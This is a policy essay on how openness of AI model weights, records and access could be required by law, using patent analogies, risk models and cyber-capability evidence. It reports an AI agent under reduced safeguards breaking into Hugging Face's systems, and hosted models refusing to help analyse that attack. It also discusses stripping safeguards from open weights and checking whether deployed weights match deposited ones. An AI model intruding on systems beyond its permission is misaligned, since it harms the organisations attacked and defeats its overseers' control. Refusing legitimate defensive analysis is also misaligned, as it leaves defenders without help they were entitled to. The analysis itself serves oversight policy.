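Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, object to calling a whole AI system open or closed. They argue that policymakers should decide separately how open each of its eight components should be. These are the data, the source code, the weights, the computing power, the system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), the operating controls and records, the applications built on the model and the people who do the work. Publishing system prompts helps outsiders notice failures, while publishing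 weights lets anyone remove the safeguards. Opening even one component can have mixed effects. For example, publishing a fraud detector's tests gives its users confidence but also shows fraudsters what to avoid.

The components also depend on each other. Open weights do little for competition if a few companies control the chips, and an open application can't give its users much freedom if it runs on a closed model. Nobel and colleagues expect some of these effects to appear only in practice, so they want rules that policymakers can revise. Their argument is a good reason not to write a law that simply demands "open models". But they offer a research agenda and don't recommend how open each component should be.

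### What a developer could get in return

A law could offer protection against distillation in return for openness. Permission to operate would be a stronger incentive, because a developer could not refuse the terms and go on selling its model. For the same reason, it is the benefit most vulnerable to the constitutional objection the raisin growers raised in *Horne*. A government could also attach conditions to public computing power or contracts without creating a new right. Free computing power would matter more to a university or start-up than to a company that already has its own data centres.

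Limited liability could correct a problem in existing law, which can favour developers who release weights "as is" over those who publish their safety tests. Nobel and colleagues argue that a developer who releases weights "as is" can say it has no control over what users do with them, and victims may be unable to trace the harm to any one company. A developer that publishes its safety tests gives claimants evidence to use against it. Nobel and colleagues suggest weaker defences for those who recklessly distribute dangerous components, and safe harbours (protection from liability for those who meet set conditions) for useful transparency. They also warn that broader liability could end volunteer projects that can't afford a lawsuit.

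Private owners can demand openness too. A copyleft licence lets anyone use and change a program, but anyone who distributes a changed version must share it on the same terms. Researchers at Yale's Digital Ethics Center want to extend this idea to AI, according to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*. Under their Contextual Copyleft AI License, a developer that trained a model on the licensed code would have to make key information about its architecture and training data freely available. In return, the developer could use the code, and the code's owners would enforce the condition.

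The Yale licence depends on courts deciding that such training is not fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Nobel and colleagues cite two rulings from 2025 that found training on books to be fair use, and one against a company that had used a legal publisher's material to build a rival research service. An American developer might therefore be able to ignore the licence. It could also hide its use of the code, which outsiders would struggle to prove without seeing the training data.

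The table sets out four possible laws based on patent rules. None is a proposal from the literature, though some of their parts come from published work and other people may have suggested similar schemes.

| Design | Patent model | What, and to whom | When | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Publication at 18 months and expiry at 20 years | Weights, to everyone | A fixed time after launch | Protection against distillation until then |
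| Research deposit | Biological deposits | Weights and internal records, to vetted researchers | At launch | Limited liability |
| Regulated access | Compulsory licences | Use of the hosted model, to rivals or researchers | On application | Longer protection against distillation |
| Publication by default | Routine publication, with secrecy orders | Weights, to everyone unless officials find a danger | After a safety review | Public computing power or contracts |

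### Publishing weights after a fixed delay

Some software companies already use licences that become open-source after a set period. Under the Business Source License, created by the database company MariaDB, anyone can read a program's source code from the start, but some commercial uses need permission. Each version switches to an ordinary open-source licence within four years. The Functional Source License, from the software company Sentry, makes the switch after two. The owner does not have to do anything for the switch to happen and cannot stop it, because users already have the code and a licence that sets the date.

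The weights of a hosted model are still on the developer's servers when the delay ends, so the public has to rely on the developer to release them. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. The Grok 2.5 licence restricted commercial products built on the model, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate*. In February 2026, when the six months were up, Musk again confirmed that xAI would release Grok 3 (TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026)). About a year after the first promise, users were complaining that it had still not appeared, though the only evidence for this is an anonymous summary of a Reddit discussion, 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*.

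Other developers have moved both toward and away from openness. Nobel and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg championed open models in 2024 but wrote a year later that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded in early 2025 that his company might have been on the wrong side of history, and it released an open-weight model that August.

A law could remove this uncertainty by having someone else hold the weights:

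1. On launch day the developer registers the model and gives an escrow agent an encrypted copy of the weights, with the software needed to run them.
2. Registration gives the developer a right to sue anyone who distils the model.
3. Shortly before the release date, a safety agency tests the model with the latest methods and can ask a court for a postponement.
4. On the date, the agent publishes the weights and the right to sue ends.

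The length of the delay largely determines what the public gets. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persisted, a frontier model published after a year would be roughly nine months behind models that anyone could already download. Researchers could still study it, but few companies would want to use it. A three-month delay would give the public a much more valuable model, but developers would want a much larger benefit in return.

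The registry would enforce the scheme mainly by refusing protection to unregistered models. A developer could avoid publication by giving up protection and relying on secrecy, or could register a modest model and keep its best one for internal use. It might also update a model every few weeks and claim that each update restarted the delay before publication. Delayed software licences avoid this by giving each version its own date, so an update does not postpone the release of the previous version.

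### A deposit for vetted researchers

A law modelled on Europe's "expert solution" for deposited microorganisms would require the developer to deposit its weights, test results and selected training records with a public body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The body would vet researchers, let them run experiments on its computers and log their work. Researchers could take away their findings but not the files. If the developer held back records, the body could end its liability protection.

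Some developers already give outsiders this kind of access voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. One evaluator is METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

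METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence "could accelerate other AI developers", so the public did not learn most of the reasons for METR's conclusion. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

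Redaction mattered much less in an earlier METR exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That exercise was about AI agents escaping their developers' control. The November assessment was about how quickly a developer's research was advancing, so its evidence was probably much more useful to rivals.

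METR's access was still valuable because it allowed a correction that nobody could have made from the public version alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

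A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full assessment. The company refused on 4 December in a letter from its UK head, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that a good reason not to publish information is not a reason to keep it from Parliament.

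A deposit law could use Byrne's distinction to set different levels of access for researchers, legislators and the public. The public body, not the developer, should have the final say on redactions, with a quick appeal to a judge. Redactions could expire after perhaps 18 months, since a training method loses commercial value as rivals catch up. Otherwise a developer could technically comply by admitting researchers and then calling everything they learned a trade secret. It could also deposit the weights with too little documentation for anyone to make sense of the results.

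### Checking that the deposited weights are the ones in use

A developer might deposit a safer or weaker model than the one it sells. The simplest check is an unannounced inspection. Inspectors from the public body would compare a hash of the deposited files with a hash of the files on the developer's servers. Developers often run compressed versions of a model, which have different hashes, so they would have to register each version. A company with many data centres might still show the inspectors a server running a registered version and use another model elsewhere.

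The public body could also buy ordinary access to the service. Since it holds the deposited weights, it can calculate how likely the deposited model was to write each answer it receives:

score = (1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the deposited model assigns to token i, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The body would compare these scores with those of answers that the deposited model generates. A consistent difference over thousands of answers would suggest that the service runs something else. But a hidden system prompt would also change the scores, so the developer would have to deposit that too.

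A newer method could give much stronger evidence. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and several other institutions, describes FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, and can then prove that a particular answer came from them. Such proofs are a poor substitute for a patent description, but they suit a deposit, because the public body already has the weights and only needs to know that they match the ones that produced the answer.

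Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment took about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took about 17 seconds. Generating the proofs took the most computing, about 72 times as much as running the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

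No developer could afford to prove every answer at that price, but a regulator would need only a sample. Suppose it chose one answer in 10,000 at random, after the developer had already sent it. The proofs would then add about 0.7% to the developer's computing costs (72 ÷ 10,000). If the developer had used a different model for 1% of its answers, the chance that 1,000 such checks would all miss it is

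0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. A developer that could not produce a proof would have to explain why.

FlashProve is not ready for this job. Pogorelec reports that its makers do not promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the working code match. FlashProve also cannot reveal a model that the developer never declared, such as a stronger one that only the developer's staff use. Regulators would more likely learn of such a model from an employee, which is one reason to adopt the stronger whistleblower protections that Nobel and colleagues suggest.

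### Compulsory access at a regulated price

A compulsory licence for a hosted model would have to require the developer to run the model on the developer's own servers for the rival. The rival could use the model but would learn little about how it works. Nobel and colleagues discuss a related duty, under which dominant providers would have to offer competitors fair terms. The price control and the application procedure are additions to their idea.

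As in patent law, an applicant would first have to seek an ordinary commercial agreement. If the developer refused, a competition authority would check the applicant's security, decide whether the refusal was reasonable and, if it was not, set a price. If a model cost $1 billion to develop and the authority expected it to process 1,000 trillion tokens before it became obsolete, recovering the development cost would take $1 per million tokens. If running the model cost another $2 per million, the price would be $3 plus a profit margin. If customers used only half as many tokens as expected, the charge for development would have to double to $2. The authority would also have to decide whether the developer could recover the cost of failed training runs. Academic researchers might pay only the running cost.

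Rivals can sometimes get access to a model without legal compulsion. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would cut off Grok Build, SpaceX's coding agent, but on 2 December the two companies agreed that Grok Build could keep using OpenAI's models. *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회…GPT-6 아스트라·솔 6.2 계속 쓴다* (송, 2026) reports that stronger defences against distillation were a condition of the deal. The success rate of attempts to extract the model's reasoning fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. An authority that compels access could set a similar measurable condition to stop rivals from using that access to copy the model. A rival might still want a legal right to access, since OpenAI had been free to end the supply.

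A developer that had to serve its rivals could still give them slower service, an older version or stricter usage limits, or raise a security objection to every applicant. Cryptographic proofs could show that rivals were getting the same weights as other customers, but not that they were getting the same speed. Nobel and colleagues warn that duties to offer fair terms need intensive monitoring. Applicants could also cheat by reselling their access or distilling the model, so the authority would need the power to cut them off.

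### Publication by default, with an exception for danger

Patent offices publish most applications and withhold the few that are under secrecy orders. A government could apply the same rule to developers that accept public computing power or large public contracts. These developers would submit each model to an independent testing agency, which would have perhaps 60 days to object. If the agency did not object, the developer would publish the weights. If the agency found a dangerous ability, it would name in writing the ability and the components to withhold, and the developer would publish the rest. The exception would lapse after six months unless new tests supported it, and either the developer or an outside researcher could challenge it in court.

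Under secrecy orders, an inventor who wants to sell an invention usually has reason to argue that it is harmless, whereas a developer that wants to keep its weights private would have reason to argue that its model is dangerous. The agency would therefore have to run its own tests, and it should require something in return for the exception. For example, the developer might have to deposit the withheld weights for vetted researchers, or repay part of the public support. The law would also have to specify what software must accompany published weights and what licence terms are allowed. Otherwise, a developer could publish the weights without the software to run them, or under a licence so restrictive that few people could use them.

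Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, start from the opposite presumption. They propose tiers of release, in which developers open a model only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They object that no common standard exists, so one company can release, after minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta, for example, released the weights of its most advanced models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. A licence does not reliably prevent misuse either. The Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

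The two approaches lead to different decisions only when the tests are inconclusive. In that case, publication by default releases the weights and the tiered approach withholds them. Because nobody can recall published weights, the tiered approach is safer for frontier models. Publication by default makes more sense for models no more capable than those anyone can already download. A law could use both approaches, much as the EU AI Act exempts open models from some requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

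## Would conditional openness spread dangerous capabilities?

Publishing a dangerous model's weights is riskier than publishing a patent on an equally dangerous invention, mainly because the weights can be used immediately. Someone who reads a patent on a new explosive still has to find the ingredients and equipment, and figure out whatever the patent omits.

Nobody can take back a published patent or a released model. Building an invention from its patent takes time, which other people can use to prepare, but they have almost no time to prepare once someone downloads a model.

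Users can also remove a released model's safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that one skilled team can do this and share the altered model with people who could not have done it themselves. Even retraining for a harmless purpose can weaken safeguards. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

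Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, wrote the framework together. One of the most durable protections it describes is keeping hazardous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had. This protection is incomplete, since a user can still supply the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search tool.

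### Harm beyond what is already possible

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, including other AI models. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds little marginal risk if library books explain it just as well.

OpenAI ran tests of this sort before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some dangerous capability. But leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well on the test, so anyone could already download a comparable model.

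The result depends heavily on the baseline. A new model may look very dangerous compared with a search engine but almost harmless compared with last month's open model, and Zhang notes that evaluators often struggle to agree on which comparison to make. Small increases in danger also accumulate. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, each 5% more dangerous than the last. Each developer can honestly say that its release changed little, yet the tenth model is more than 60% more dangerous than the starting point. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to periodically review the accumulated increase as well as each new release.

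### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of publishing a frontier model depends largely on how far the best open models lag behind it. According to Zhang, Bengio and colleagues repeated an estimate in February 2026 that the lag is six months to a year.

Some newer estimates of the lag are shorter. Edwards and Emberson (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January, using an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

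Public benchmarks may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions.

For safety, specific dangerous abilities matter more than average ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and nearly seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.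 The two studies used different tests, so the gap may not have widened.

The choice of test made a large difference for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the model scored 57 on an index of nine tests of economically useful work, close behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.

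Kimi K3's hacking ability was much weaker. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

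K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result mainly suggests a danger to small and poorly protected organisations.

Few attackers can run K3 on their own machines, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). A petty criminal would have to rent chips or use someone else's copy of the model.

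### Who gains from a release

Commey modeled mathematically who gains when a developer publishes an AI model's weights and who loses when it withholds them. In the analysis, the developer has already trained a dual-use model that three groups might use.

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as hostile states and organised criminal groups, can look for a substitute if the developer withholds the model. They might steal the weights, distil the hosted version, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model.
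- Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly use whatever is easy to get.
- Defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who protect computer systems.

The developer can keep the model on its own servers, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it immediately with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any. Commey assumes that the developer sticks to its choice and that a substitute is either good enough or useless.

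If the developer withholds the model, each group finds a substitute after a random delay. The rate λ at which it does so stays constant, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is exp(−λt). Publication gives everyone the model for certain. If the model's usefulness to a group is q, publication adds on average

q·exp(−λt)

to the capability the group would otherwise have had at time t.

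Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The table shows what publication adds if the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1).

| Group | λ per year | Added after one year | Added after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
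| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

Defenders gain more from access to a model than sophisticated adversaries do, because the adversaries are more likely to have found a substitute. A developer that withholds a model to keep it from a hostile state may delay hospitals and volunteer programmers for longer than it delays the state. If the state already has an equivalent model, withholding doesn't weaken it.

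Commey chose these rates to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. Modest changes can reverse the result. In his full baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95), and after one year defenders gain only slightly more than adversaries (0.47 versus 0.43). If the model were 30% more useful to adversaries than to defenders, adversaries would gain more.

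### Why the defenders' gain does not settle the question

Opportunistic attackers gain the most, since hardly any of them would have found a substitute. Suppose one unit of capability does as much harm in any attacker's hands as it does good in a defender's. After a year, publication would then have added 0.50 units of good and 1.39 units of harm, and defenders would have to use the model almost three times as effectively to offset the harm. The real weighting could be quite different, because each opportunistic attacker might do little damage but there might be many of them. Commey also counts the permanent loss of control as a separate cost of publication.

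Defenders who have the model must still find flaws, write repairs and get people to install them, while an attacker needs just one flaw that everybody missed. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term.

Safeguards reduce the harm somewhat even though users can remove them. Commey assumes, again with illustrative numbers, that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but do nothing to stop sophisticated adversaries, and that they make defenders' work 13% less effective.

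Commey compared the four policies by combining their benefits and harms into a single score under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders early access in 31.3%, keeping the model on the developer's servers in 18.3%, and publishing with few safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the assumptions, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Keeping the model on the developer's servers did best in only 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Its share also depended heavily on the amount of opportunistic misuse, rising from 2.5% in the quarter of cases with the least misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

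Commey's treatment of substitutes has a weakness that matters for any publication law. He assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, but when a rival developer publishes comparable weights, everyone gets them on the same day, opportunistic attackers included. Suppose that this happens after six months on average, which is roughly what the current gap suggests. Everyone's rate is then at least 2 a year, and after one year publication has added no more than exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 for any group. Most of the extra danger from publishing a frontier model would fall in the first few months. (This is an extension of Commey's model, not one of his results.)

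### A head start for defenders

Giving selected defenders early access helps only if they protect their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish this work and τ the length of the head start in years. Commey gives the chance of success as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat the adversaries if they had unlimited time. The rest of the formula is the chance that either side finishes before the head start ends. If defenders take six months on average (μ = 2), adversaries have the baseline rate of 0.95 and the head start lasts six months, the chance is

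2/2.95 × (1 − exp(−1.475)) ≈ 0.52.

Adversaries would find a substitute first about 25% of the time, and in the remaining 23% of cases the developer would publish before either side had finished. Doubling the head start to a year raises the chance of success to 64%. If defenders work twice as fast instead, the chance rises to 74%, so paying for more people to repair software could do more good than a longer delay.

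Project Glasswing is an attempt to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access through the project. AISI describes the model as one of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. Anthropic kept the weights, so the head start lasts until attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models in July, which suggests that the restriction gave defenders at least a few months.

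How much protection those months produced depends on repairs. A flaw that a Glasswing partner has found and reported still endangers users until somebody fixes it, so the number of discoveries is a poor measure of success. Repairs also appear harder to speed up than discoveries. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes an exponential rise in known vulnerabilities, expects it to take a long time to level off, and cites a press report that emergency response teams were under strain. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes AI-assisted discoveries to the people who can act on them. Commey notes that the announcement reported progress in receiving and ranking flaws but gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed them.

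Publishing a security fix can temporarily help attackers. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were public but before they reached users. A published fix shows a capable reader where the weakness was, much as a patent shows a competitor how a product works. A head start therefore ends too early if it ends when programmers finish writing the fixes, because users don't have them yet.

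Commey recommends tying the end of a head start to milestones, such as tested repairs and the number of systems protected. He also wants support for organisations that could not otherwise do the work. This support matters because a developer's chosen partners may be large companies with good security teams, while volunteers write much of the software those companies rely on.

### Misuse, defence and safety research

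Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and groups associated with governments already use AI to assist their operations. In October 2026 so many critical vulnerabilities came to light that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. He is more cautious about a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, because that industry has long been an easy target.

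This evidence does not show how much of the harm came from open weights, and the public record probably undercounts that harm because nobody can monitor how people use downloaded models. Open models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

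Open weights have also helped defenders when hosted models did not. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which distributes open models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI later found that one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. As Commey recounts, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. Its staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events without sending sensitive material to another company.

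The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports two opposite reactions. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about the defenders they have in mind, since Hugging Face employs AI engineers and most hospitals do not.

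The Hugging Face case supports giving defenders private copies of a model more clearly than it supports publishing one. Commey suggests that emergency responders could keep a vetted model on their own computers. The developer would not have to release that model to anyone else. Companies that host models could also offer identified responders an emergency mode that refuses fewer requests and securely logs what the responders do.

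Safety researchers have a stronger need for weights. Some study a model's internal workings, which they cannot do through an app. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders with the weights can check a developer's claims. But much of this work doesn't require releasing the newest model publicly. Vetted researchers could study a frontier model on a secure computer, and everyone else could study older ones.

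Vetting would exclude some people with good ideas but no credentials. Their contribution is hard to estimate in advance, but wartime secrecy orders give some reason to take it seriously, since inventions kept secret for longer led to fewer follow-up inventions for several years.

### Thresholds for releasing weights

According to Tse and colleagues, nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They judge a release by what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society could cope with the harm. Under their framework, a release is too dangerous when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. The same model might therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years, if hospitals and power companies have improved their security.

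The framework sets a lower threshold for open models than for hosted ones, because a developer cannot add protection after publishing the weights. Developers following it test the most dangerous version a skilled user could make, since the version they release may be much safer, and then place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after users modify the model | Publishes the weights |
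| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted users or a hosted service |
| Red | Crosses a red line, for example on biological weapons or cyberattacks | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider hosted access followed, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Ament and colleagues later used the model to attack Firefox through unfinished updates. Their result shows that a careful, staged release can still give attackers a useful tool, but it doesn't prove that the release was a mistake, since a closed model might have done the same.

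The framework relies on an overall judgement instead of a separate threshold for each factor. That is sensible for a developer acting in good faith, but a company that wants to publish could judge its own model generously. A law would need an independent tester and more precise limits.

The tester would also have to act on incomplete evidence. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that plans to publish weights has to decide whether to go ahead despite such doubts.

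### How much capability each design would spread

The research deposit would spread the least capability of the four designs for conditional openness, because researchers never take the files away. The main danger is that someone steals the files.

In Commey's model, each new route to a capability adds to λ, the yearly rate at which adversaries acquire it. If a deposit created a 5% yearly risk of theft, λ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.00, and the adversaries' chance of having the capability within a year would rise from 61% to 63%. The increase is small because Commey assumes they have plenty of other routes. Theft would matter much more for an AI model well ahead of its rivals, so the public body might leave the most capable models at the developer's site and send its researchers there.

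Regulated access for rivals and researchers is also fairly safe, because the developer keeps the weights. The main danger is that an approved customer distils the model and publishes the result. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that preventing distillation attacks would slow Chinese developers but not stop them, which suggests that one more customer would make a limited difference. Even so, a law that requires a developer to serve its rivals should let the developer apply the same safeguards to them as to everyone else.

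Publishing frontier models by default would be reckless, because any danger that testers missed would become permanent. If a law limits default publication to models no better than existing open ones, the tester must check each dangerous ability separately, because average scores can be misleading. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on general work but was far behind them at hacking, and another model could be far behind on general work but close at hacking.

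The risk of delayed publication depends mostly on the length of the delay. If comparable open weights appear after six months on average, with the same constant rate as in Commey's model, there is a 61% chance that none exist three months after a model's launch and a 14% chance after a year. Publishing at three months would usually give the public, attackers included, something new. Defenders would also have only a 35% chance of finishing their work before both the adversaries and the publication date, with the same illustrative rates as before. Waiting a year is much safer, but by then the model is worth much less to the public.

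A fixed delay also applies regardless of what the model can do. It would be better to publish on the scheduled date only if an independent tester found no dangerous ability beyond those of existing open models, and otherwise to postpone. But under this rule, the least cautious developer in the world could lower the standard for everyone else each time it published a more dangerous model. The law should therefore also set a limit on dangerous abilities that no rival's release could raise.

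## Would conditional openness help competition without discouraging investment?

A delay before a model's weights are published gives defenders time to prepare and the developer time to earn back what it spent on the model. A law that required publication too soon might discourage developers from training the next one.

### The length of protection

In 1969 the economist William Nordhaus described the trade-off in setting the length of a patent. A longer term leads firms to attempt inventions that would otherwise be unprofitable, but it also keeps prices high for longer on inventions they would have made anyway. The term is best when extending it further would do as much harm through high prices as good through new inventions.

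Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate his model in a simple form. A firm pursues an invention if

p × min(t, L) × π ≥ c

where p is the chance of success, t is the patent term in years, L is the number of years before the invention becomes obsolete, π is the yearly profit under exclusivity and c is the cost of the research. The firm profits only until the patent expires or the invention becomes obsolete, whichever comes first. If an AI model is obsolete after 18 months, a two-year term and a 20-year term reward its developer equally, and under either one the public gets the model too late to want it.

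Choosing the term also requires knowing how strongly research responds to it, and Budish and colleagues found essentially no credible evidence on this, despite nearly half a century of research in the field. Most studies of national patent reforms, including one covering 60 countries over 150 years, found no measurable rise in domestic research. But a reform in one country may barely change the rewards for a firm that sells worldwide. Budish and colleagues' own work on cancer drugs implies that an extra year of protection raises research by 7% to 24%, but only under an assumption they call very strong. The patent evidence is therefore not enough to determine the right term for AI models.

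### Recovering a billion dollars

An invented example shows what is at stake when a product ages quickly. A developer spends $1 billion on a model. In the first month it earns a margin of $150 million (revenue minus the cost of running the model), and the margin then falls by 10% a month as newer models draw customers away. After T months, the total margin in millions of dollars is

1,500 × (1 − 0.9ᵀ).

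The developer recovers its $1 billion after about 10.4 months. Suppose the law makes it publish the weights at some point, and its margin then drops to zero because other companies can offer the same model at cost. If it has to publish after six months, it earns $703 million, a loss of $297 million. Publishing after 12 months gives it a profit of $76 million, and publishing after 24 months gives it $380 million. If it never had to publish, its profit would eventually reach $500 million.

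The value left for the public shrinks just as fast. The model's monthly margin, a rough sign of how much customers value it, falls to 53% of its first-month level after six months, 28% after 12 and 8% after 24. At the end of a 20-year term, the model would earn less than a cent a month.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the margin falls. The table gives the developer's profit or loss in millions of dollars.

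| Monthly fall in margin | Months to recover cost | Published at 6 months | At 12 months | At 24 months | Never published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9 | −205 | +379 | +1,124 | +2,000 |
| 10% | 10.4 | −297 | +76 | +380 | +500 |
| 15% | Never quite | −377 | −142 | −20 | 0 |
| 20% | Never | −447 | −302 | −254 | −250 |

If competition cuts the margin by more than 15% a month, no length of protection makes the model profitable, because too much of the margin is gone before the law takes effect. A margin that halves every four months falls by about 16% a month, just above that threshold.

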